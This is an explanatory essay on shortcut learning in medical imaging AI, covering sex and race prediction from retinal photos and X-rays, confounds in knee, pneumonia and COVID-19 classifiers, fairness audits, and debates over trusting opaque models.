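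In the teaching experiment, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of eye photographs looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing a man's eye and a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Everyone then saw a short presentation on the new cues and practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each. This training took about 15 minutes. Finally, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

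| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before the lesson, neither group did significantly better than guessing. This result supports the earlier claims, which had been made without a human baseline. After the lesson, both groups were right about two times in three. As with the chick sexers' pictures, years of experience gave no advantage once someone had pointed out where to look.

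People judged pairs of photographs, so their scores are on the same scale as an AUC. Their 66% equals the network's AUC on one test set and is somewhat below its 0.73 on the other. They had learned to do the task roughly as well as this network, but it was a weak one, and the best network would judge about 97 pairs in 100 correctly. On single photographs, the same people would probably have been about 61% accurate.

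Half of the beginners in the chick study took the test twice without a lesson, but no group did so here, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the description of the cues and how much from 50 rounds of practice with feedback. It is also unclear why both groups did worse after practice than during it.

An earlier attempt at teaching was less successful. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online that explained the angle between two veins, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then tested people on 50 more, one at a time. The 210 participants, 30 of them ophthalmologists, averaged 54% and the best reached about 70%, which was better than chance but of little practical value. The researchers thought the angle was the easiest cue to judge by eye, so it seems that careful measurements can detect a difference that is too slight for most people to use.

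### What saliency maps leave out

Peng (2018) wrote in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Google's announcement of the original result, that the team had "opened the 'black box'" by mapping which pixels mattered most. The maps were more informative for blood pressure than for sex. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know what each map was for, agreed that the vessels stood out in 98 of 100 blood pressure maps. For sex, they reported the optic disc in 78% of maps, the vessels in 71% and no specific structure in 50%, with many maps counted in more than one category. The disc and the vessels include most of what a doctor would look at in such a photograph.

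Poplin and colleagues also trained separate networks just to produce those maps, because the mapping method needed a special network design. These networks were smaller and less accurate, and the one that scored 0.97 may have used features other than those the maps highlight.

In a 2025 study of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small vessels of the retina, Delavari and colleagues examined whether the disease looks different in men and women. From a large collection, they selected 2,967 photographs in which the two sexes were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so that a network could not easily use those differences to predict sex. Ethnicity was not matched perfectly, since 240 of the men's photographs and 136 of the women's came from white patients. But a rule based on ethnicity alone could have been right at most about 55% of the time, and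 the better of their two networks was right 69% of the time.

The saliency maps differed sharply between the sexes. They highlighted the macula and little of the disc in women, but the disc and the vessels further out, and little of the macula, in men. The researchers hypothesized that women with diabetes might be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the advanced form of diabetic eye disease, in which fragile new vessels grow.

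The maps are compatible with that explanation and with many others. A bright patch over the macula could mean that the network responds to swelling, small haemorrhages, the thickness or colour of healthy tissue, or the absence of something that men tend to have there. Delavari and colleagues write that the maps do not establish which features or lesions the network used. Only 100 of the 2,967 photographs showed the advanced form of the disease, 59 from women and 41 from men, so new vessels can hardly explain most of the correct answers for men.

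The pattern may not be related to diabetes, because ordinary differences between the sexes might produce the same maps. Delavari's team linked it to diabetes because their maps of healthy eyes marked the same places in both sexes. But in a study that was not about diabetes, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used a network designed to show how much each small patch of a photograph adds to the result. Most of that network's evidence for men came from the optic disc and most of its evidence for women from the macula, as Delavari and colleagues themselves reported in 2023.

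In the 2023 study, researchers got further by using the pictures to form guesses and then measuring real eyes. Men's vessels branch slightly more, but the measurements don't show whether the network uses the branching or something else in the same place. Testing that would require changing only the branching in a photograph and checking whether the network's score changes.

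## Predicting race from X-rays that radiologists cannot tell apart

Researchers found a few of the cues that separate men's retinas from women's and taught them to doctors, but they have had less success with race in X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that standard neural networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical scan. They tested several explanations but could not determine which features the networks used.

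The patients reported their own race, which served as the label. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category that depends on how people see themselves and are seen by others, and they point out that people differ more genetically within races than between them. A network may therefore predict the label from anything that differs on average between people who call themselves Black, White or Asian in an American hospital, such as their illnesses, work, access to care or the way staff took the X-ray. Accurate predictions do not necessarily mean that the network has found a biological difference.

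Race labels are also less consistent than patients' ages. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded that category in different ways. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each patient the race recorded most often across their hospital admissions, which suggests that the records were sometimes inconsistent.

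### Results inside and outside the training hospitals

The main tests used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a third from Emory University in Atlanta. The table gives the AUC for telling Black patients from other patients.

| Images used for training | Patients | AUC, same source | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
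| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 | not tested |

Each chest X-ray network did almost as well at the other two hospitals as at its own. A network that relied on a quirk of one hospital, such as a marking on its images, would have done much worse at the others. The result for hand X-rays is less certain, because the test set had only about 140 people and the paper also gives the AUC as 0.91.

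The main text reports no human baseline, only a widespread, mostly unspoken belief among radiologists that recognising race from a scan is almost impossible. This is weaker evidence than there is for the retina, where ophthalmologists did no better than guessing when tested. Radiologists have no reason to practise the task, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that radiologists may simply lack the training for it.

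### Body size, breast density and disease

Gichoya and colleagues tested possible confounds in two ways. They measured how well a simple model could predict race from the suspected confound alone, and they checked whether the networks could still predict race when the confound was roughly constant.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
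| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.61 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.57 (CheXpert) |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.65 |

The image networks did far better than any of these models. They also reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass, and 0.95 for Black patients among X-rays with no recorded disease, so neither body mass nor recorded disease can be the main cue.

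But these tests cover only what someone wrote down. Body-mass index is calculated from height and weight, so two people with the same index can carry their fat in different places, and an X-ray shows where. Similarly, a disease label may record that a heart is enlarged but not by how much.

When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with their other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but the researchers do not discuss it in the main text.

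Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black Americans have denser bones on average and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues capped brightness at 60% of the maximum, which should remove most of that difference. The AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. They could not check whether some bone remained visible.

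### Blurring, filtering and masking

The researchers removed many kinds of detail and parts of the body from the images to see whether the signal depended on any one of them.

A low-pass filter blurs an image, removing fine detail and keeping broad areas of light and dark. A high-pass filter removes those broad areas and keeps the detail. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were severely degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the images had no recognisable structures and the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays.

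Information about race is present both in the broad pattern of an X-ray and in its fine texture. This does not prove that a network trained on ordinary X-rays uses both, because a network trained on filtered images can use only the information that remains after filtering.

Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels had little effect, and the AUC stayed above 0.95. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, a picture of 16 grey squares, the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

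The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares to test whether the predictions depended on one part of the image. Removing any one square made little difference to the predictions, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. Images without the lungs gave better predictions than the lungs alone, but neither matched the full image. When the researchers covered the areas that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

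These results rule out a cue in just one place, such as a letter in the corner or the shape of the heart. The classifier could still be using something that affects the whole picture, such as a difference in contrast, which would show up in all nine squares.

Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site also predicted race, so they cannot have relied only on recognising the equipment. They could still have detected differences in how staff used the same machine.

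### How staff take and process the picture

Later work has paid more attention to those differences. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burns and colleagues predicted race from a histogram, a count of the pixels of each shade of grey. A histogram contains no shapes, since shuffling an X-ray's pixels would leave its histogram unchanged.

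The mix of greys depends on the patient's body and position, the exposure and the contrast settings. Staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, and those pictures look different from ones taken standing up. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Lotter found in 2024 that settings of this kind, including the view, contribute a great deal to a network's ability to detect race. Lotter also reported that reducing their influence narrowed the differences between groups in how often models missed disease.

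This is probably part of the answer, but a single setting cannot be all of it. Suppose staff used the portable machine for 60% of Black patients and 40% of White patients. A rule based only on the type of machine would have an AUC of 0.60. For an AUC of 0.98, staff would have to use the portable machine for about 98% of one group and 2% of the other. Several settings together could predict race better, but the same habits would have to exist in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, because the networks worked in all three places. That could happen if, for example, patients of one race tended to arrive sicker everywhere.

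Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation, saying that two of their hospitals imaged all patients in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's result casts doubt on that assumption.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, also conclude that models tell racial groups apart by how staff acquired the images and not by anatomy. Their system compares two large sets of X-rays, proposes differences in words and ranks them by how well they fit all the images. On 57 pairs of sets where radiologists already knew the main difference, the top-ranked difference was correct 47% of the time, falling to 23% on the hardest pairs. The conclusion about anatomy also seems too strong because the system can propose only differences that a language model can describe, and would miss any part of the race signal that can't be put into words.

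Ultrasound most clearly shows that confounds can produce a race signal. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues trained networks on heart videos from two Californian health systems. The networks predicted sex well, but their AUCs for race were only 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 when the researchers tested the same network at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

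The researchers then changed the mix of men and women in each racial group of the training data. When both groups were half male, the AUC for White against non-White patients was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex, as the data moved towards an all-male White group and an all-female non-White group. Changing the racial mix had little effect on how well the networks predicted sex.

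Duffy and colleagues suspect that race prediction in other scans similarly relies on many confounds at once. Their experiment shows that a confound can create the signal, but not how much of the X-ray signal comes from confounds. On X-rays, age, sex, disease and body size together predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65. Duffy and colleagues also warn that careless reports of the X-ray result could spread the false idea that races are distinct biological kinds.

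In other scans, the signal seems to come from outside the organ being studied. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI, reports that networks predicted race very accurately from single images, even after the researchers had removed the heart from them. The networks did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. They responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts, so anatomy and the scanning process may both contribute. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) raises the same possibility for microscope images of tissue, where staining and scanning may differ between groups of patients.

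### Encoding race and using it

A diagnostic model can encode a patient's race without using it to diagnose disease. A neural network first turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers, called learned features, and a final layer combines them into a score for each disease. The network encodes race if the features contain enough information to predict it, but it uses race only if that information affects the disease scores.

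An invented example with two features shows how a model's features can reveal a patient's group without affecting the disease score through that difference. Suppose the disease score is the sum of the two features. A patient from one group has feature values of 3 and 1, and a patient from another group has 1 and 3, so both get a disease score of 4. Subtracting the second feature from the first gives 2 for one patient and −2 for the other. If the rest of each group follow the same pattern, this difference identifies the group perfectly, but the disease score does not depend on it.

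In *Reading Race*, an early version of Gichoya's study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, then froze its features and trained a new final layer to predict race. They reasoned that success would suggest the network had learned to recognise race without being trained to. The model predicted race with an AUC of 0.86.

Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on several networks, including two that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. The table shows the AUCs on CheXpert.

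| What the network had trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never seen an X-ray, but its features predicted race as accurately as the disease model's did. A high score on this test therefore does not show that a model learned about race while learning to diagnose, or that it uses race to diagnose. A score near chance would be more informative, because a final layer can't use information that the features lack.

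Glocker and colleagues next trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the disease model's features allowed, but it was no better at detecting disease. They also examined the main directions in which the features varied between patients, and found that the one that best separated sick from healthy patients had little to do with race. The scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) differed slightly for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but cautioned that their methods could miss a weak effect.

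Kim and colleagues measured more directly how much classifiers use information about race, with 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They fitted weighted sums of the features from six large, pretrained networks to detect each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. Then they subtracted the part of each feature that race could predict, refitted the weighted sums and recorded how far the AUC fell.

| Patient characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Loss in disease AUC after removing it |
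|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The features encoded race more strongly than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure reduced performance 12 times as much as removing information about race. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how strongly each characteristic is associated with the findings. Heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so it helps to predict them, whereas sex and race are of little help in predicting most of the ten findings.

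The subtraction removed only the information about race that a weighted sum can detect. A small neural network could still predict race from the corrected features with an AUC of 0.91, higher than the weighted sum's AUC before the correction. Kim and colleagues also kept the networks' features fixed, while hospitals often use models trained further on the task. Their result is good evidence that simple classifiers built on fixed features make little use of race, but much weaker evidence about other models.

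### Disagreement about fairness audits

The argument matters because diagnostic models make different mistakes for different groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* drew attention to the problem in 2021. As Gichoya and colleagues summarise it, such models would wrongly label more Black and female patients as healthy than White and male ones.

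Glocker and colleagues asked how much of this gap came from differences between the patients. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients were a few years younger than White patients and more of their X-rays were normal. The researchers drew new test sets in which the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rates of disease.

| | White | Black | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
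| Patients with a finding passed as normal, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Patients with a finding passed as normal, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Matching removed nearly all of the first gap but did not narrow the gap for pleural effusion. In MIMIC-CXR, the model also raised fewer false alarms about effusions in Black patients, so a different threshold might close the gap there. In CheXpert, the model was worse at distinguishing Black patients with effusions from those without. Its AUC after matching was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients.

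Matching helps find the cause of a gap, but the gap remains in the hospital. If a model misses more disease in younger people, and a hospital's Black patients are younger, more of them go home untreated whether or not the model uses race. Matching also cannot correct the labels. If doctors overlooked disease more often in one group, the model's similar mistakes will match the records and appear correct.

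Others see it as a warning sign that a model encodes demographic traits at all. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research from 2024 in which the models that were best at predicting demographic traits also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suggested the models were using those traits as shortcuts. One of them, Haoran Zhang, advised hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough of it.

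A correlation across models is only suggestive, and Kim and colleagues found a different pattern. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest disease AUCs averaged 0.07 across nine models, and removing race from the features barely changed it. One of the two models that depended most on race had the smallest gap. Part of the gap was probably chance variation in the smaller groups, since the groups' average AUCs were almost the same. Kim and colleagues recommend starting an audit with the characteristics most closely associated with each disease at the hospital in question, alongside the usual comparisons by race and sex.

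Attempts to remove the race signal have had modest results. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a disease model. At the hospital that supplied the training data, race remained as easy to predict from the model's features. At another hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59 with hardly any loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and their immediate surroundings lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for disease from 0.74 to 0.70. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images makes race harder to detect.

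Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the racial signal could be removed, because it survived nearly everything they did to the images. They preferred to measure how a model performs for each racial group and to design models for equal results. That seems the better priority, since a wrong diagnosis harms patients whether or not the model's features encode race.

### Checking a signal that nobody can see

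When a model relies on a hospital marking, a doctor can find the marking, cover it and confirm that it is gone, but nobody can look at a cropped or filtered X-ray and confirm that the information about race is gone. Radiologists looking at the high-pass images would surely have wrongly concluded that no information about the patient remained.

Reviewing a model's diagnoses one at a time does not solve the problem either. Banerjee and colleagues argue that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists would be unable to tell from the images. This is slightly overstated, because a radiologist who reads the same X-ray may well notice a missed disease. But radiologists aren't usually shown the patient's race, so the mistakes would look unrelated.

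Some researchers compare two saliency maps, one for disease and one for race or sex, and treat overlap as a sign of a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes an earlier use of this method on brain scans, where people could not interpret the cues. The method is harder to apply to chest X-rays because, if the race signal is spread over the whole image, the maps are likely to overlap somewhat even when the disease model does not use race.

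A more direct way to check whether the race signal has been removed is to train a new classifier to predict race from the altered images or features. The signal is still there if the classifier succeeds. Even after a failure, a more flexible classifier might still succeed, as the small neural network did on Kim's corrected features.

An auditor needs to know each patient's race to count a model's mistakes by race and find out whether it harms one group. In the data Gichoya and colleagues used, race was unknown for 15% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR and 28% of those in CheXpert. They recommend that medical image collections include self-reported race whenever possible.

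## Knee X-rays that seemed to reveal diet, and when accuracy justifies trust

The race signal in X-rays may come partly from the body and partly from how staff take the pictures, and nobody has fully separated the two. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling avoided this problem by choosing traits that a knee cannot show. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), they trained neural networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a person avoided beer or refried beans.

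### Beer and beans

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee arthritis. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were over 25,000. The labels came from surveys of what the participants ate and drank, according to Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research*. The researchers used ResNet18, a small, standard network for classifying pictures. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

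Hill and his colleagues ruled out chance, but they also wrote that the networks were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". To find out what the networks might be using instead, the researchers tested what else networks could predict from a knee X-ray. ZME Science reports scores of 98.7% for the patient's sex, 98.2% for the clinic and 92.1% for race. It calls these scores accuracies, but they may be AUCs, because it also calls the two diet AUCs accuracies. Networks could also identify the maker of the X-ray machine and the year the X-ray was taken.

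The clinic is a useful clue because different clinics see different people. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already identified the clinic from X-rays in the same collection with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied significantly between clinics.

One clue of this kind could explain the result for beans. If, hypothetically, women made up 63% of the people who avoid beans and 37% of those who eat them, knowing only a person's sex would give an AUC of 0.63. The result for beer would require a split of 73% to 27%, which is a lot to expect from one clue, but several weaker clues together could produce it.

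The researchers tried to remove the differences between clinics and between machines. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts "only marginally successful", because the networks then picked up other patterns.

None of this proves which cues the diet networks used. The researchers warn that a network that can learn to recognise a clinic does not necessarily do so when its task is to predict diet. Their conclusion depends partly on the lack of any plausible way for eating beans to visibly change a knee. Some of the signal probably does come from the body, since men's knee bones are generally larger than women's, but that difference is a sign of sex rather than diet.

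### Pneumonia and the hospital

Six years earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had found a similar problem in chest X-rays, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained their pneumonia model, the one that could recognise a hospital by a metal token, on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

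The 0.931 was misleading even about the hospitals it came from. On Mount Sinai's X-rays alone the AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's alone it was 0.733. The combined figure can be higher than both because an AUC is calculated from pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and the two can come from different hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH's, so in about 73% of the pairs the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those pairs right without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that this rule alone has an AUC of 0.861.

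A network could easily apply the rule, because a second network trained to identify the hospital was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from the two sites. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was the cause, the researchers built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases from each hospital varied.

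| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at the original hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

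A model whose performance falls can still be better than the alternatives. In Indiana, the network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on data from only one.

Training at a single hospital does not remove confounds either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Anyone could have seen the reversal, but the researchers noticed it only when they went through the images by hand.

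### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

During the pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect COVID-19, taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any difference between the sources therefore separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 older ones from the NIH.

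The network did well on held-out images but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, where both classes came from the same region, but those networks also did badly on the other collection. Simpler models had the same problem, as did networks tested only on infected patients whose X-rays a radiologist had described as showing signs of the disease.

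Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but they often also highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, at most four in 1,000 had a greater effect. The test used only one pair of X-rays, but it is much better evidence than a saliency map because it shows that changing the marker changes the network's estimate.

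Later work on COVID-19 X-rays has found cues that are harder to notice. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) treats contrast and sharpness as shortcuts built into such collections. It trains networks to detect shortcuts and tests them before use. The networks had to find a planted shortcut and score close to chance on data without one. They found the planted shortcut perfectly, and their AUCs on the other data were between 0.49 and 0.56. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), more data may not help. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in a large pretrained model can carry over into every diagnostic system built on it.

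*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes a remedy that follows from the pneumonia experiment. If a shortcut works because disease is more common in one group than another, developers can correct the scores for that difference without changing the network's features. The method detected collapsed lungs much better than earlier methods did, in a task where the shortcut is the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. But developers must know which groups to correct for, and with the beer network they would have had to guess.

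### Checking for a shortcut

Each of the usual checks has a blind spot.

| Check | Result that suggests a shortcut | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on data from elsewhere | Performance drops | Shortcuts that also work elsewhere |
| Match the groups on a suspected confound | Performance drops | Confounds that nobody recorded |
| Train a network to predict something absurd | It succeeds | Whether the real model uses the same cues |
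| Train a network to predict the clinic or machine | It succeeds | Whether the real model uses that information |
| Alter the suspected cue | The model's answer changes | Cues that nobody suspects or can see |

The most common test is to try a classifier on outside data, but DeGrave and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on that alone. In both of their collections, infected patients tended to be positioned differently from the others, so a network could use position as a shortcut and still do well on the outside X-rays. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

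An absurd target helps expose shortcuts only if it really is unrelated to the anatomy in the image. Before 2017, many eye doctors would probably have thought it absurd to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. They would have taken a network's success as proof of a shortcut and missed a real difference in anatomy.

Altering a cue is the most direct way to check whether a classifier relies on it, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* (2026) describes a network that predicts whether a patient's other knee will also need replacing within five years. Its AUC was 0.837, compared with 0.675 for predictions from the patient's ordinary clinical record. Blanking out leftover markings on the X-rays hardly changed the result, so they were not an important cue. But when the researchers blacked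 out the joint, the AUC was still 0.800. The rest of the image might show the shape of the leg bones or the patient's weight, which would be medically relevant, or it might show how a particular clinic takes X-rays.

Software can also make subtler changes than a black rectangle. *RoentMod* (2026) presents a model that edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts. Such edits need checking too. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to make an uninfected patient's X-ray look like one with COVID-19. Besides changing the lungs, it often changed the markers and the edges of the image, because it had learned from the same confounded images. The method was good for discovering possible cues, but it could not isolate the effect of the disease.

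### Trust based on reliability

Even a model that passes every check may depend on a cue that nobody thought of. People have long disagreed about how much this matters.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, discuss computer simulations with too many steps for any person to check. If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could never be justified in believing it. Durán and Formanek build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, and the drinker need not know how the machine works.

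They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- tests that the program does its mathematics correctly and that its results match the world
- agreement between different models of the same thing
- a history of successful and failed uses
- expert knowledge

The beer network would do better on this list than it should. Its predictions matched the surveys more often than chance, and other networks would probably have made similar predictions, since the same confounds were available to them. The clearest objection is that experts know of no way that beer could show in a knee, but Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own.

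An AUC of 0.73 is too low to rely on when judging one person. If it had been 0.97, a reliabilist could accept the network's prediction about whether a patient at one of those clinics avoids beer. That would still not justify believing that beer affects the knee, because predicting who avoids beer does not test that claim.

A more serious problem is knowing when past accuracy will carry over to new cases. Under reliabilism, a reliable process should keep working in similar situations, but which situations count as similar depends on the cue the network uses. A new X-ray machine makes little difference to a network that relies on the shape of the bones, but may make a network inaccurate if it relies on features specific to the old machine's images. Someone who knows only a network's past accuracy cannot tell which kind it is.

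Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and answers part of this objection. Durán argues that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" and that a model may be reliable in only one place. The example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, which had been successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

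Durán also argues that technical performance is just one kind of evidence. A model should fit established scientific concepts and knowledge, and hold up when other researchers debate it and try to replicate it. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. Its AUC was 0.954, and when they shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the network had not simply memorised the photographs, but it cannot rule out a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and any confound. For Durán, the result gives no reason to believe that anyone is a criminal, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that are not visible in a face.

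By the same reasoning, the beer network was never reliable in the sense that matters. That seems right, but the same standard would have counted against the first retina networks, because no accepted theory in 2017 predicted they would work. Durán acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet explain how to weigh different kinds of evidence when they conflict. Such conflicts arise with new discoveries.

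### Trust based on reading the model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not have to accept a model they cannot understand when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends models people can read, such as a short list of rules. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. Collecting so much information also makes errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, nearly three in four forms will contain at least one mistake.

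Rudin considers explaining a complex model afterwards a poor substitute for using an interpretable one. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong. Saliency maps leave out even more. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

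If the clinic had been one of the inputs, a readable model would have exposed the beer shortcut, because readers would have seen the problem with a rule such as "men at the second clinic drink beer". But the network's inputs were pixels, and readers can learn very little from even a short rule about individual pixels. Someone would first have to turn each picture into measurements, which can also hide a confound. If a rule linked wide bones to beer, readers would still have to realise that wide bones indicate a man. Similarly, the petal-width rule for irises is easy to read, but readers can't tell from it that the two blue flags came from different colonies.

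In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that readable models usually lose little accuracy. If many good models exist for the same data, which is called the Rashomon effect, some of them are likely to be simple. This applies mainly to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Rudin worked on one such problem in New York, predicting which manholes would catch fire or explode. Complex methods did no better than a weighted sum, which engineers could read well enough to point out problems in the data.

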